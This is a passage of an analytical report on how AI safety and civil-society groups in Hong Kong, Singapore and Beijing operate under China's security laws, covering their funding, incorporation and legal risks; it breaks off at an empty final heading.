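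The Hong Kong authorities do not appear to have named the organization or announced any charges since. Dissolution would not have ended CLB's legal exposure. Officials warned in 2021 that disbanded groups would remain criminally liable, after the Confederation of Trade Unions, the city's largest pro-democracy labor group, decided to disband, as Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong Security Bureau warns disbanded groups will remain criminally liable* (2021) reports. In March 2023 national security police took four former members of the confederation in for questioning and reportedly seized their phones and computers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *4 ex-members of Hong Kong pro-democracy labour group taken by national security* (2023).

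CLB's archive went offline with its website. Bandurski, in *Lingua Sinica Newsletter, 17 June*, called it a nearly complete record of Chinese labor since the 1990s and hoped that someone had safely stored a copy. Independent records of mainland labor have become scarcer since then. Haime (2026), in *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record*, reports that Guangzhou police detained the activist Feng Rui in September 2026. He and several volunteers had compiled a long report on labor rights incidents in 2025. Police released him on bail in October. *China Labor Trends*, an independent outlet that collected labor data and academic research, closed on 1 October 2026, citing the difficulty of sustained work on labor issues in China. People who document labor disputes therefore face pressure well beyond Hong Kong's security law.

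### Amnesty International and Initium Media

Amnesty International left Hong Kong before anyone charged it with an offence. On 25 October 2021 it announced that it would close both of its offices there. The local section, which taught human rights to the Hong Kong public, closed at the end of that month. The regional office, which did research and campaigning on East and Southeast Asia and the Pacific, was to close by the end of the year and pass its work to other Amnesty offices in the region.

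Amnesty cited the national security law, which it said had made it effectively impossible for human rights groups to work in the city without fear of serious reprisals from the government. It also said Hong Kong had long been an ideal regional base for international organizations.

Amnesty could continue its regional research because it already had offices elsewhere in Asia, but it lost its local staff and its contact with schools and the public in Hong Kong, where it had worked for more than 40 years. In April 2025, Hong Kong activists abroad started a new section, Amnesty International Hong Kong Overseas, registered in Switzerland. The new section can speak freely about the city, but its members cannot safely run a classroom program there.

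Initium Media is a Chinese-language news site that began in Hong Kong in 2015 and covers the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan. In August 2021 its editor-in-chief, Susie Wu, announced that it would move its headquarters to Singapore. She wrote that the road to freedom had become harder and pointed to Hong Kong's fall in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom ranking. Singapore ranked far below Hong Kong that year, at 160th out of 180 countries and territories compared with 80th.

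Singapore therefore probably appealed to a news site about China because its government, though it restricts reporting on Singapore's own politics, has less reason to punish reporting on Beijing's. Wu did not give this as a reason.

Initium kept its name, readers and subject after the move. It was still covering Hong Kong's media in June 2025, when Bandurski's newsletter cited its reporting on a contested election at the Hong Kong Journalists Association. The move took its headquarters out of the city it covers and did not improve its access to the mainland, where censors had blocked the site since 2015. Any reporter it employs in Hong Kong is still subject to Hong Kong law.

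### How far the comparison with AI safety groups holds

The similarities are mainly in how the groups operate. An AI safety group in Hong Kong would probably depend on foreign donors, because few local ones fund the subject. Its work would concern the mainland, and it would rely on some people who live there. Its bank records and laptops would hold the names of donors and mainland contacts, the same kind of material that police seized on 12 June 2025. If Beijing's security office investigated the group, the rules of 13 May could prevent it from warning its partners.

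CLB differed considerably from AI safety organizations. Han was a leader of the 1989 protests, and CLB helped workers sue their employers and bargain with them. Its donors included foreign governments, whereas private foundations usually fund AI safety work. The Chinese government promotes AI safety, and Concordia AI can work from Beijing and hold a public forum in Shanghai, neither of which CLB could have done.

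However, official support for a subject does not necessarily protect independent work on it. The Communist Party also claims to represent the working class and runs the country's only legal trade union, with which CLB cooperated. CLB's records were sensitive because it gathered information about unrest independently and published it abroad. An AI safety group that runs reading groups or hosts scientists does very different work. A group that published a database of accidents and dangerous model behavior at Chinese AI companies would be much more like CLB, especially if foreign officials used the data to argue for export controls.

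Official attitudes can also change within a few years. CLB was expanding and finding new mainland partners in the early 2010s, shortly before the crackdown that began in 2014. An AI safety group that had to leave Hong Kong could probably move its research as easily as Amnesty did, but it would have more trouble replacing its reading groups.

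## AI safety groups that work from Hong Kong

The reading groups that would be hardest to move out of Hong Kong are new. AI Safety Hong Kong (2026) announced its launch on 8 April on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It held its first webinar on 28 April and its first reading group on 14 May. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit that works mainly with governments in Southeast Asia, and the Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub, which is part of the University of Hong Kong, do related work.

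### Why AI Safety Hong Kong works from the city

In its application on Manifund, an American nonprofit that runs a funding website, AI Safety Hong Kong concedes that Beijing, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Shanghai may have more of China's leading laboratories and engineers. It argues that its work has more leverage in Hong Kong because Chinese AI companies incorporate, raise capital and launch abroad from the city. It also cites Hong Kong's separate legal system and the government's plan to make the city a "superconnector" between the mainland and world markets. It points to the growing number of people who cross from Shenzhen for its events as evidence that it can reach the mainland.

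The team's biographies suggest a simpler reason for working from Hong Kong, which is that the organizers already had careers there. The application does not give this reason. Kenneth Chan, who runs the group day to day, is managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong, the local branch of a movement whose donors fund much of AI safety. Another organizer works in banking in the city, and a third has a law doctorate from the University of Hong Kong.

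Recent share listings support part of the claim about Chinese AI companies. In a July 2026 newsletter, *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*, Colville reports that the start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax were already listed in Hong Kong, as was Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Moonshot AI was raising money to qualify for a listing, potentially within six months. Kling AI, which makes video-generation models, planned to list within a year, and 01.AI planned to list in 2027. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he had no immediate plans to go public. Colville attributes the rush to the companies' need for cash, since models are expensive to build, competition keeps prices down, and indebted local governments can offer only limited help.

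The Hong Kong government encourages the trend. Its finance chief, Paul Chan, called the city a "launch pad" for AI firms (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms*).

Chinese AI companies raise capital in Hong Kong, as their listings show. The listings are weaker evidence that the companies incorporate there, and no evidence that they do research there, because a company can sell shares in the city while its registration and engineers stay elsewhere. The listings also bring investors, bankers and lawyers with an interest in these companies to Hong Kong. AI Safety Hong Kong has begun to address that audience. It plans research on AI in the city's financial sector, and an investor who had been an early OpenAI employee spoke at its webinar *Why AI Safety is a Capital Allocation Problem*. It is unclear whether investors could get a Chinese developer to take more care over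 catastrophic risks, or would want to.

### Attendance, volunteers and budgets

The group reports in its application that more than 50 people usually watch its monthly webinars live and that 20 to 25 attend its monthly reading groups. The webinar figure is plausible, since the page for the investor's talk showed 79 people planning to attend. The group also writes that it turns away half of those who register for its reading groups, but about 40 registrations for 25 to 30 places would mean roughly a third. It claims a six-month record, although the application was online by 12 August, four months after the launch. It may be counting the months of preparation.

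The application gives no figures for attendees from Shenzhen or attendees who work at Chinese AI companies. These would be the most useful figures, because the group's case for Hong Kong depends on reaching the mainland industry. The group admits it might remain "a small English-speaking bubble". It wants to translate its materials into Chinese and is talking to other China-focused groups that already translate popular courses.

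A handful of volunteers do the work around full-time jobs. They plan two five-week introductory courses with 10 to 15 participants each, and they are the local partner for ML4Good and TARA, two AI safety training programs that have not run in the region before. They are also helping students start a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They ask for one of three sums:

| Budget | What it would pay for |
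| --- | --- |
| $20,000 | Another year of the current program, with basic incorporation, shared office space, outreach and marketing |
| $60,000 | The above, plus larger venues, a room for 12 months that serves as registered address, full incorporation as a company limited by guarantee, an application for charity status, research and Chinese translation |
| $85,000 | The above, plus a conference for about 150 people in mid-2027 and travel to conferences abroad |

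The core team would go unpaid under all three budgets. Charity status under Section 88 of the Inland Revenue Ordinance would help the group raise money from local donors, but it would also subject the group to the tax department's national security condition.

AI Safety Hong Kong had raised no money when it applied for funding on Manifund. Its Manifund page showed no bids on 12 August 2026. By 21 November, the page had a comment, about three months old, that began "Approved!", and an organizer had thanked the commenter. Manifund releases pledges only if a project both reaches its minimum goal and gets approval, so the comment does not establish that the group received $20,000, and the page gave no amount.

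A grant through Manifund would work much like fiscal sponsorship, which suits a group still deciding whether to incorporate. Since Manifund is American, the group's first outside money would probably come from abroad.

### How the group handles political risk

The application lists four ways the project could fail: dependence on a few volunteers, audiences that never go on to work in the field, trained people leaving for jobs abroad, and failure to reach the mainland. It addresses political risk in a separate statement. There the group says it limits itself to public education, research and meetings, makes its events and materials public, and takes part in policy through official consultations instead of lobbying. It also says that none of its activities contravene "any applicable national security laws".

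That last sentence is the group's own assessment. The precautions are still sensible, because a group that publishes what it does is harder to accuse of deception, and the government invites comments through consultations. The group has already made a submission this way to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau about Hong Kong's Five Year Plan.

Two of the group's plans fit the statement less well. Its smallest budget includes "advocacy outreach", and one of its planned papers would examine gaps in the government's AI strategy. Both are ordinary work for a policy group, but in Hong Kong hostile newspaper articles have often come before official pressure, and a newspaper could quote these lines to attack the group.

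The group's openness also does little to protect the people who attend. They register through Luma, an American events site, and the organizers approve them individually, so the group holds a list of names that includes people from the mainland. The group would protect attendees better by keeping less of that information, and for less time, than by making any statement about the law.

### AI Safety Asia

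AI Safety Asia is harder to locate. AI Safety Asia (2026) datelined its 2 March press release Hong Kong, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists the organization in Manila. The Manila address may come from its training program. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) describes a 12-week fellowship, also listed in Manila, for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia. In its Manifund funding request, AI Safety Asia calls itself a "global non-profit" and names no country of registration.

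Its leaders have strong ties to Hong Kong. Edward Tsoi, the co-founder and chief executive, advises a master's program at the city's Lingnan University and founded a Hong Kong charity that supports education in Myanmar, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. He also once sat on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong. Alejandro Reyes, the chief strategy officer, is an adjunct professor at the University of Hong Kong. The organization's analysts contributed to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The report does not list the cities where these analysts work.

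At least one grant also goes through Hong Kong. Luminate, a philanthropic organization founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, committed $110,000 over 12 months in 2025 to DotAsia, according to its grant record *DotAsia Foundation*. The record lists AI Safety Asia in brackets after DotAsia's name. DotAsia, which runs the .asia internet domain, is a Hong Kong company limited by guarantee, and it says its foundation has been a tax-exempt charity in the city since February 2014 (DotAsia, 2024).

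This looks like fiscal sponsorship, though neither party has confirmed that, and AI Safety Asia may have registered a company elsewhere. On the available evidence, the group has leaders with careers in Hong Kong, uses a Hong Kong channel for at least one foreign grant, and runs most of its program in other countries. It gives no reason for the Hong Kong connection, but Tsoi's career and an established charity that could receive the money would be enough to explain it.

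Little of the organization's work directly concerns mainland China. Its Brookings report covers Southeast Asia, and its 2026 sessions in India brought together experts and officials from several countries. It is therefore better evidence that a regional nonprofit can be run from Hong Kong than that the city gives access to Chinese laboratories.

### A hub with a university behind it

The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub does not need to take the steps that AI Safety Hong Kong is trying to fund, because the University of Hong Kong already has a legal identity, a payroll and bank accounts, and can sponsor visas. The hub's aims include increasing dialogue between China and the United States on AI, training policymakers across South, Southeast, West and Central Asia, and making recommendations that would help Hong Kong become a center for AI governance.

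The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub lists board members from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (a state-backed research institute), the University of Southern California and the investment firm Two Sigma. These advisers give it connections that a volunteer group would take years to build. One of its first fellows works on AI policy issues between China and the United States.

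On 12 April the hub's circle met at a Hong Kong hotel for the Victoria Harbour Roundtable, a closed-door Track 1.5 dialogue. One of its three themes was AI safety, alignment and regulation across borders. A different institute at the university had held a public conference on 10 and 11 April with over 400 participants and 38 speakers, according to the HKU Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026).

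Being part of a university also helps the hub work on the mainland. The Overseas NGO Law has an exception for school exchanges, so the hub can run a joint project with Tsinghua as one university working with another. To do the same, AI Safety Hong Kong would have to file a temporary activity or find a university to work through.

A hub at the university gives up independence. The university is publicly funded, the city's Chief Executive is its chancellor, and its leaders can end a project that embarrasses them. This makes the hub well placed to host officials but badly placed to publish a harsh report about a Chinese company or ministry.

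AI governance currently has official support in Hong Kong. In December 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore held a forum on it in the city. Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, said there that Hong Kong could become an important platform for global dialogue on the subject, according to 谢 (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. But AI governance is a broad term. AI Safety Hong Kong complains that the government focuses mostly on building and spreading AI, and that the little discussion of risk tends to be about bias, privacy and transparency.

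### Four activities under Hong Kong's security laws

No prosecutions for AI safety work in Hong Kong are publicly known, but this offers little reassurance because the oldest of these organizations was founded only in 2024 and none has yet tested the legal limits. The wording of the laws is a better guide to which activities are risky.

The offences that matter most to these groups are collusion, disclosure of state secrets or intelligence, and external interference. Collusion requires a foreign party and one of the listed acts, while external interference requires improper means. The national security law applies whether or not a group is incorporated, since Article 37 also covers unincorporated bodies and permanent residents.

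A reading group meets almost none of these elements. AI Safety Hong Kong's first reading group session was on *Machines of Loving Grace*, a public essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Most of the essay is about the benefits of AI, but it also argues that democracies should keep a lead in the technology and limit their adversaries' access to chips. People who discuss that argument, or even agree with it, have not asked a foreign government for sanctions. The next session, on whether more capable AI systems are also becoming less aligned with human wishes, had no obvious political content.

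The more realistic danger is a careless remark, such as an engineer from Shenzhen describing an unreleased model to a room that includes foreigners. Ordinary product details should not meet the 2024 Ordinance's test for a state secret, but the engineer could still face penalties under mainland secrecy law or from their employer. Organizers can reduce this risk by asking participants to discuss only published material.

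Accepting a foreign grant involves a foreign party, but the offence also requires a forbidden act. Nothing in AI Safety Hong Kong's three budgets resembles sanctions or the disruption of government. Luminate's commitment to DotAsia shows that a foreign funder was willing to fund this kind of work at a Hong Kong charity in 2025.

The offence of external interference comes closer to applying. Suppose a foreign foundation that pursues political ends paid the group to answer a government consultation on AI. The foundation could count as an external force, taking its money would count as working with it, and the purpose of the answer would be to influence policy. The only missing element would be improper means, which include making a material misrepresentation. The group should therefore state plainly who paid for the work. Even a lawful grant can cause trouble, because police can freeze property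 before any trial, and a group with a budget of $20,000 would not survive a freeze for long.

Publishing an evaluation that shows a Chinese model to be unsafe is riskier, and the risk depends largely on how the evaluators got access. If they download a publicly released model and find that it gives usable help with weapons, the finding is hard to call a state secret because they produced it themselves from a public product. If they rely on a leaked internal test from a laboratory, prosecution for secrets offences becomes a serious possibility. The national security law does not define "intelligence" about national security, so publishing a flaw in a model that government departments use could raise the question of an offence even without a leak.

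A collusion charge would require more than bad publicity for a Chinese company. If a foreign government read the evaluation and banned the model on its own initiative, the evaluators would not have requested the ban. If a foreign agency had paid for the tests in order to justify sanctions, and the evaluators knew it, prosecutors would have most of what they needed for a case. In most cases, a libel suit by the company seems more likely than prosecution. The political consequences could still be severe, because the evaluators would resemble China Labour Bulletin, which also published unwelcome facts about the mainland with foreign money.

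Briefing a foreign government carries the most legal risk because the foreign party is a state. Beyond that, the risk depends mostly on what the briefer asks for. Presenting published test results without making a request involves none of the listed acts. Recommending that Washington tighten export controls on chips for Chinese AI companies could count as requesting sanctions or "other hostile activities". The briefer also risks disclosing secrets, especially by passing on what mainland researchers said in confidence. The external interference offence fits less well because it concerns influence on China's or Hong Kong's policy, and the briefer usually wants to change the foreign government's policy.

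AI Safety Asia already works with foreign officials. It planned to follow its summit session in New Delhi with closed-door calls with interested governments and a private memo to attendees. It also held a reception in the city with Canada's High Commission and Britain's AI Security Institute. The session was about how governments should cooperate in an AI emergency, such as a cross-border cyberattack, and nothing in it resembled a listed act. But closed meetings make it harder to prove later what people said. AI Safety Hong Kong avoids this problem for now, since the only government submission it reports went to Hong Kong's own government.

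## Concordia AI, a Beijing organization with a Singapore office

From Beijing, Concordia AI tests Chinese AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, helps write national standards, and works with one of China's leading laboratories. This work would be risky or out of reach for the Hong Kong groups. Concordia has also had an office in Singapore since at least 2025, though it has no obvious need for one because it can do all this at home.

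### Founder, legal form and money

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, described his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025. He came to AI about ten years earlier, through Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. He became interested in governance and went to Britain, where he was a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia around the same time. He had once been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography *Brian Tse* (2023).

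The organization was first called Concordia Consulting and still used that name in October 2023 for a survey of about 160 pages. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) summarized the survey for English-speaking readers. By 4 December, the date of the Singapore biography, the organization was called Concordia AI.

Tse calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise", which usually means an organization with a social aim and some business income. Social enterprise is not one of the three forms in which nonprofits register in the mainland. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls Concordia a "Beijing-based startup". That description and the word "consulting" in the old name would both fit an ordinary company. Concordia may have registered as a company, as many independent groups in the mainland do, but this is a guess.

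Concordia AI's event pages and Tse's conference biographies do not name its funders or the legal entities behind its two offices. The company registers in China and Singapore should show the entities' legal form, and Concordia may name its donors elsewhere.

Knowing who funds Concordia AI would explain a good deal about its Singapore office. A company in Beijing can charge Chinese clients for advice but cannot easily take foreign grants. A Singapore nonprofit could accept those grants and spend them on staff and events in Singapore, though China's Overseas NGO Law would restrict what it could pay the Beijing team to do. Concordia's independence is also hard to judge without knowing its funders, particularly because it advises the government on the subject it studies.

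### Standards, laboratories and international dialogue

Tse divides the work into three parts. In the first, Concordia takes part in national committees that set AI safety standards and gives expert advice to government bodies. Tse is also an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, and advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai on governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*. The podcast's host suggested that Concordia's nearest Western equivalent is FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does safety research and organizes international meetings. Tse agreed that the missions overlap but said Concordia differs in its role in national policy and standards.

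The second part is work with Chinese AI developers on safety frameworks, which are written rules for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to train further or release. Concordia's main achievement here is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line that gives early warning and calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line at which the developer should suspend development or release. Concordia's staff also contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception by the model. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

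Tse says the framework closely resembles those of leading American laboratories and the European Union's code of practice, which would make it easier for Chinese and foreign companies to compare safety practices. Shanghai AI Lab cannot impose it on commercial developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the framework's effect depends on whether those companies adopt it or regulators borrow from it.

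The third part is dialogue between China and other countries. Tse attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, has managed its contacts with the United Nations, later summits and Track 2 dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (*Kwan Yee Ng*). She helped write the first edition of an international scientific review of AI risks, which some 30 countries support, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her again as a contributor.

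Concordia's largest regular event is a forum on frontier AI safety, which it has held every July since 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia reported that the first year's speakers included the heads of two Chinese state laboratories, three members of a United Nations advisory body on AI, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international review. Bengio spoke again in 2026, when the program covered openly released models and AI systems that improve themselves. Xi Jinping attended the conference that year, the first Chinese president to do so.

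### Testing Chinese models from Beijing

In late 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia launched it because companies assess their own models without a common standard or independent checks, and most outside tests happen only once, so they cannot show trends.

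In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Publishing such results looked risky for a group in Hong Kong, but Concordia does it from Beijing and launched the new version of its platform at a conference that the president attended. It probably helps that the platform covers both American and Chinese models, so its results do not single out Chinese companies, and that the findings come from Concordia's own tests instead of leaked documents. Concordia's working relationships with officials and laboratories, which a new volunteer group in Hong Kong lacks, probably help too.

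The Chinese government has little reason to dislike Concordia's message to foreigners. Tse wrote an opinion article for the American magazine *Time*, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He told the podcast that he had pitched it to the editor and that the process was straightforward. Concordia evidently does not need a Singapore address to publish abroad. However, the article did not sharply criticize Chinese policy, which would have been a better test of Concordia's freedom to publish abroad.

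### What could move to Singapore

Much of Concordia's work depends on access to Chinese institutions. Tse told the podcast that technology and policy circles are closely connected in all of China's AI cities, whereas he sees a gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. This makes it valuable for Concordia, which advises both companies and officials, to be there in person. A Concordia survey mentioned in the same interview found 31 groups in China with several papers on AI safety, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

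| Activity | Where it happens | Could it move to Singapore? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National standards committees and advice to government | Mainland | No |
| Safety frameworks with Chinese laboratories | Mainland | Only in part, because the work depends on close contact |
| July forum at the World AI Conference | Shanghai | No, though Singapore could host a different forum |
| Risk monitoring platform | Launched in the mainland, presented in both places | Mostly, wherever the team can get access to the models |
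| Newsletter and yearly reports on China | Written for readers abroad | Mostly, at some cost in contacts |
| United Nations, summits and Track 2 dialogues | Several countries | Yes |
| Research and events on Singapore and Southeast Asia | Singapore | Already there |

The last column is a judgment based on the nature of each activity, since Concordia has announced no plan to move any of them. The activities closest to Chinese decision-makers are probably the hardest to move. If Concordia had to leave the mainland, it could still describe and test Chinese AI from outside, but it would lose most of its influence over how Chinese institutions deal with the risks.

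### How the Singapore office grew

Tse took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, when his biography called Concordia "Beijing-based". The first sign of a lasting presence in Singapore is Concordia's undated job-board advertisement, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*. It mentions Concordia's July 2024 forum but not its 2025 reports, so it probably dates from the second half of 2024 or the first half of 2025.

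The advertisement asked for someone willing to work in Singapore for at least half the year. The person would write about AI governance in China, Singapore and Southeast Asia, plan events, and support Concordia's "growing presence in Singapore". Candidates had to read and understand Mandarin at a professional level, and Concordia preferred citizens or permanent residents of Singapore. These criteria suggest that the job connects China and Singapore, since a purely local program would not need Mandarin and an office meant as a refuge for Beijing staff would be unlikely to favor Singaporeans.

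On 3 December 2024 Concordia held a closed workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up to develop ways of testing AI systems. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries discussed how to find, measure, reduce and monitor risks. According to Concordia's summary, which does not attribute views to individuals, participants thought it might be too early for formal testing standards because the science was still changing. They saw more promise in jointly building open sets of tests that different countries could use with their own rules. Some wanted shared environments for testing models and joint exercises in which experts try to make models misbehave. Working with the foundation gave Concordia a link to the Singapore government on a subject it already worked on with laboratories in China.

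In July 2025 Concordia published *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, which it presents as the first comprehensive study of the subject. In the report, Concordia argues that a small state can influence international norms on AI safety even if it does not build the most powerful models. Jonathan Lee, who co-wrote the report and presented it at several events, works for Concordia from Singapore and previously worked on foreign affairs and defense for the Singapore government.

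At another event, Tse and Lee appeared with Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Vanessa Wilfred, an official at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator. Wilfred was on the founding team of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The event page describes Concordia as having "offices in Beijing and Singapore".

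The office's opening date is less clear. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), dated 26 April, describes Concordia as "Beijing-based", but it repeats the 2023 biography word for word, so the organizers may have reused the old text. In autumn 2025, Tse mentioned having an office in Singapore in an interview whose host introduced Concordia as "Beijing-based". Concordia kept its Beijing base when it added the Singapore office, whereas Initium Media moved its headquarters.

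The regulator's involvement has since become more direct. On 22 January 2026 Concordia held a public event on frontier AI safety with support from IMDA and SGInnovate, a state-owned company that invests in technology start-ups. The program covered the latest international scientific review, the Shanghai AI Lab framework and Concordia's monitoring platform, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, so much of the content came from Concordia's work in the mainland. Through its Singapore office, Concordia presented that work to foreign researchers, companies and officials, some of whom might not travel to Shanghai.

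### Tse's case for Singapore

Asked about Singapore as a venue for dialogue, Tse gave several reasons for having an office there. He praised its AI research and its record of hosting international meetings, including a conference that produced a consensus document on safety research. He said that many leading American and Chinese companies have offices in the city, and that it has an active AI testing industry and its own AI Safety Institute. He also stressed its neutrality between the United States and China, which he said makes it "pretty well placed" for meetings between East and West.

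These are reasons for choosing Singapore over other foreign cities. Some also apply to Hong Kong, which has strong universities, hosts international conferences and is on Tse's own list of China's leading cities for AI safety research. Singapore's neutrality is not one of them, because Hong Kong is part of China. An American official or company lawyer who hesitates to attend a meeting in Beijing might hesitate over Hong Kong for the same reason. Tse did not compare the two cities in that answer, or mention the national security law, foreign grants or the mainland's rules on nonprofits.

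### An additional program or insurance against trouble

The Singapore office appears to be a regional program of an organization that remains in Beijing. It may also be a fallback from which part of Concordia could continue if the mainland authorities turned against it.

The public record fits the first reading well. The Singapore work has its own subject, local staff and partners in the Singapore government. Tse still runs the organization from Beijing, where he gave the podcast interview. The office also grew while conditions in the mainland were improving for AI safety work. In the interview, Tse cited three signs of this: in 2024 a major meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, in February 2025 the national emergency plan added AI risks, and in April 2025 Xi spoke to the Politburo about "unprecedented" risks from AI. Concordia used the opportunity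 to expand in the mainland too. It also launched a platform that gives Chinese models poor marks, and it would probably have been more careful about doing so if it had expected trouble.

The case for seeing the Singapore office as insurance rests mostly on what a prudent director would do. People usually prepare for trouble before it comes, and China Labour Bulletin was still growing shortly before the 2014 crackdown. Concordia works with foreigners on a subject that Beijing treats as a national security matter. Its newsletter explains Chinese policy to foreign readers, and in October 2026 it covered China's new export controls on AI and the government's talks with Washington. Any of this could become sensitive if relations with the United States worsened.

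Tse has not said whether he sees Singapore as a refuge, but he might stay silent even if he did, because saying so would embarrass the officials whose committees Concordia attends. The office's public work does not settle the question either, since it would hold the same workshops and publish the same reports whether or not it also served as a refuge.

If Concordia AI could no longer work in Beijing, its Singapore office could keep the newsletter, the testing work and the international dialogues going, and protect staff who can live in Singapore. But the standards work would stop, and colleagues who stayed in Beijing would gain no protection. The regional program therefore better explains why the office exists. A wish for some protection may have made the decision to open it easier, but no public evidence shows that it did.

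How Concordia has organized the office would be better evidence. A Singapore entity that belongs to the Beijing organization could not easily outlast it. A separate nonprofit whose directors live outside the mainland would be much better placed to carry on, although Concordia might also set one up just to receive grants for its regional work. The entity's accounts would be stronger evidence, because reserves far larger than a few reports and workshops require would suggest plans for more than a regional program.

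Staff changes would also be informative. Hiring more Singaporeans to study Southeast Asia would fit a regional program. Moving the people who run the monitoring platform out of Beijing, or publishing from Singapore findings that Concordia had held back in the mainland, would be harder to explain that way. The easiest precaution would be to keep copies of the test results and research archive in Singapore, so that they could not vanish overnight as China Labour Bulletin's did, but this would leave no public trace.

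## AI Governance Exchange and the funding of a Singapore nonprofit

Concordia's finances in Singapore are private, but another small group, AI Governance Exchange, published the cost of starting a nonprofit there. In spring 2025 the group had two members, who worked remotely on their own savings and had raised no money in the previous year. They asked donors on Manifund to fund the nonprofit, which would connect Chinese and Western people working on AI safety.

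The founder, Yuanyuan (Sarah) Sun, is a former machine-learning engineer with two physics degrees from Oxford. Her colleague Jeffery Wang had been a policy researcher in Beijing at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They wrote a newsletter together, *China AI Frontier*. Sun says in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* that the group would explain the Chinese government to Western organizations that were discussing hotlines and crisis protocols with China. It would also send Chinese laboratories material such as the European Union's code of practice, and help other groups demonstrate dangerous AI abilities in ways that would convince Chinese policymakers.

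Sun was in a hurry because ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, was about to take place in Singapore, with a workshop on AI alignment on 23 April. Many Chinese and American researchers cannot easily visit each other's countries, and she wanted to be there when both groups came to Singapore.

### What the $5,000 would buy

Sun budgeted $5,000 to set up a company limited by guarantee. Singapore's company law explains each of the four items.

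She put $2,000 toward incorporation and legal advice. The company's constitution must state its purposes and the amount of each member's guarantee. Singapore has registered no new guarantee companies with share capital since 15 August 1984, according to LawPlayer, a site that reproduces the Companies Act, so the founders could not raise money by selling shares. The constitution's wording matters to donors, who want a charitable purpose, and to the registrar, who can refuse a company on grounds of national interest. Founders without a Singapore digital identity also have to pay a registered agent to file the papers.

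Another $1,500 would pay for a nominee director, a local resident who holds the post for a fee while the founders do the work. Section 145 of the Act requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore. According to *Who can be a director*, by the law firm DLA Piper, a citizen, a permanent resident or the holder of an EntrePass, a visa for entrepreneurs, can fill the post. A foreigner on an ordinary Employment Pass first needs the labor ministry's consent.

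The nominee takes a risk for the $1,500. The Act puts the same duties on every director, according to DLA Piper, so a nominee who has never met the staff is still responsible for late accounts or misused money. A nominee who is the only resident director also cannot validly resign under the Act. A cautious nominee might therefore turn down a group with foreign donors and Chinese contacts, or ask for more money.

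Sun set aside $1,000 for a company secretary, bookkeeping and help with the first audit. The secretary must live in Singapore, and the directors must appoint one within six months. DLA Piper's *Corporate Law in Singapore* lists the yearly duties of an ordinary limited company, which include keeping accounts, holding a general meeting, and filing returns with the company registrar and the tax office. Small private companies can usually skip the audit. A nonprofit set up as a guarantee company cannot, however small it is, because Singapore law counts only companies with share capital as private. The $1,000 therefore looks tight for all three services.

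The last $500 would rent a "virtual" registered office. A company must have an address in Singapore where officials can deliver notices and the public can visit during business hours, but it does not have to work there.

The director, the secretary and audit, and the address are yearly costs, so the company would need about $3,000 a year to exist. That is 3% of a $100,000 grant but 25% of a $12,000 one.

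Sun also asked for $7,000 to $15,000 for a month of work in Singapore. The larger sum included $8,000 in stipends for two people. The budget omits work passes, which foreigners generally need if they do more than attend meetings and conferences. Appointing a nominee director does not change their immigration status. The budget also omits the time and paperwork needed to open a bank account, which can be slow for a new company whose owners and donors live abroad.

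### What the group raised

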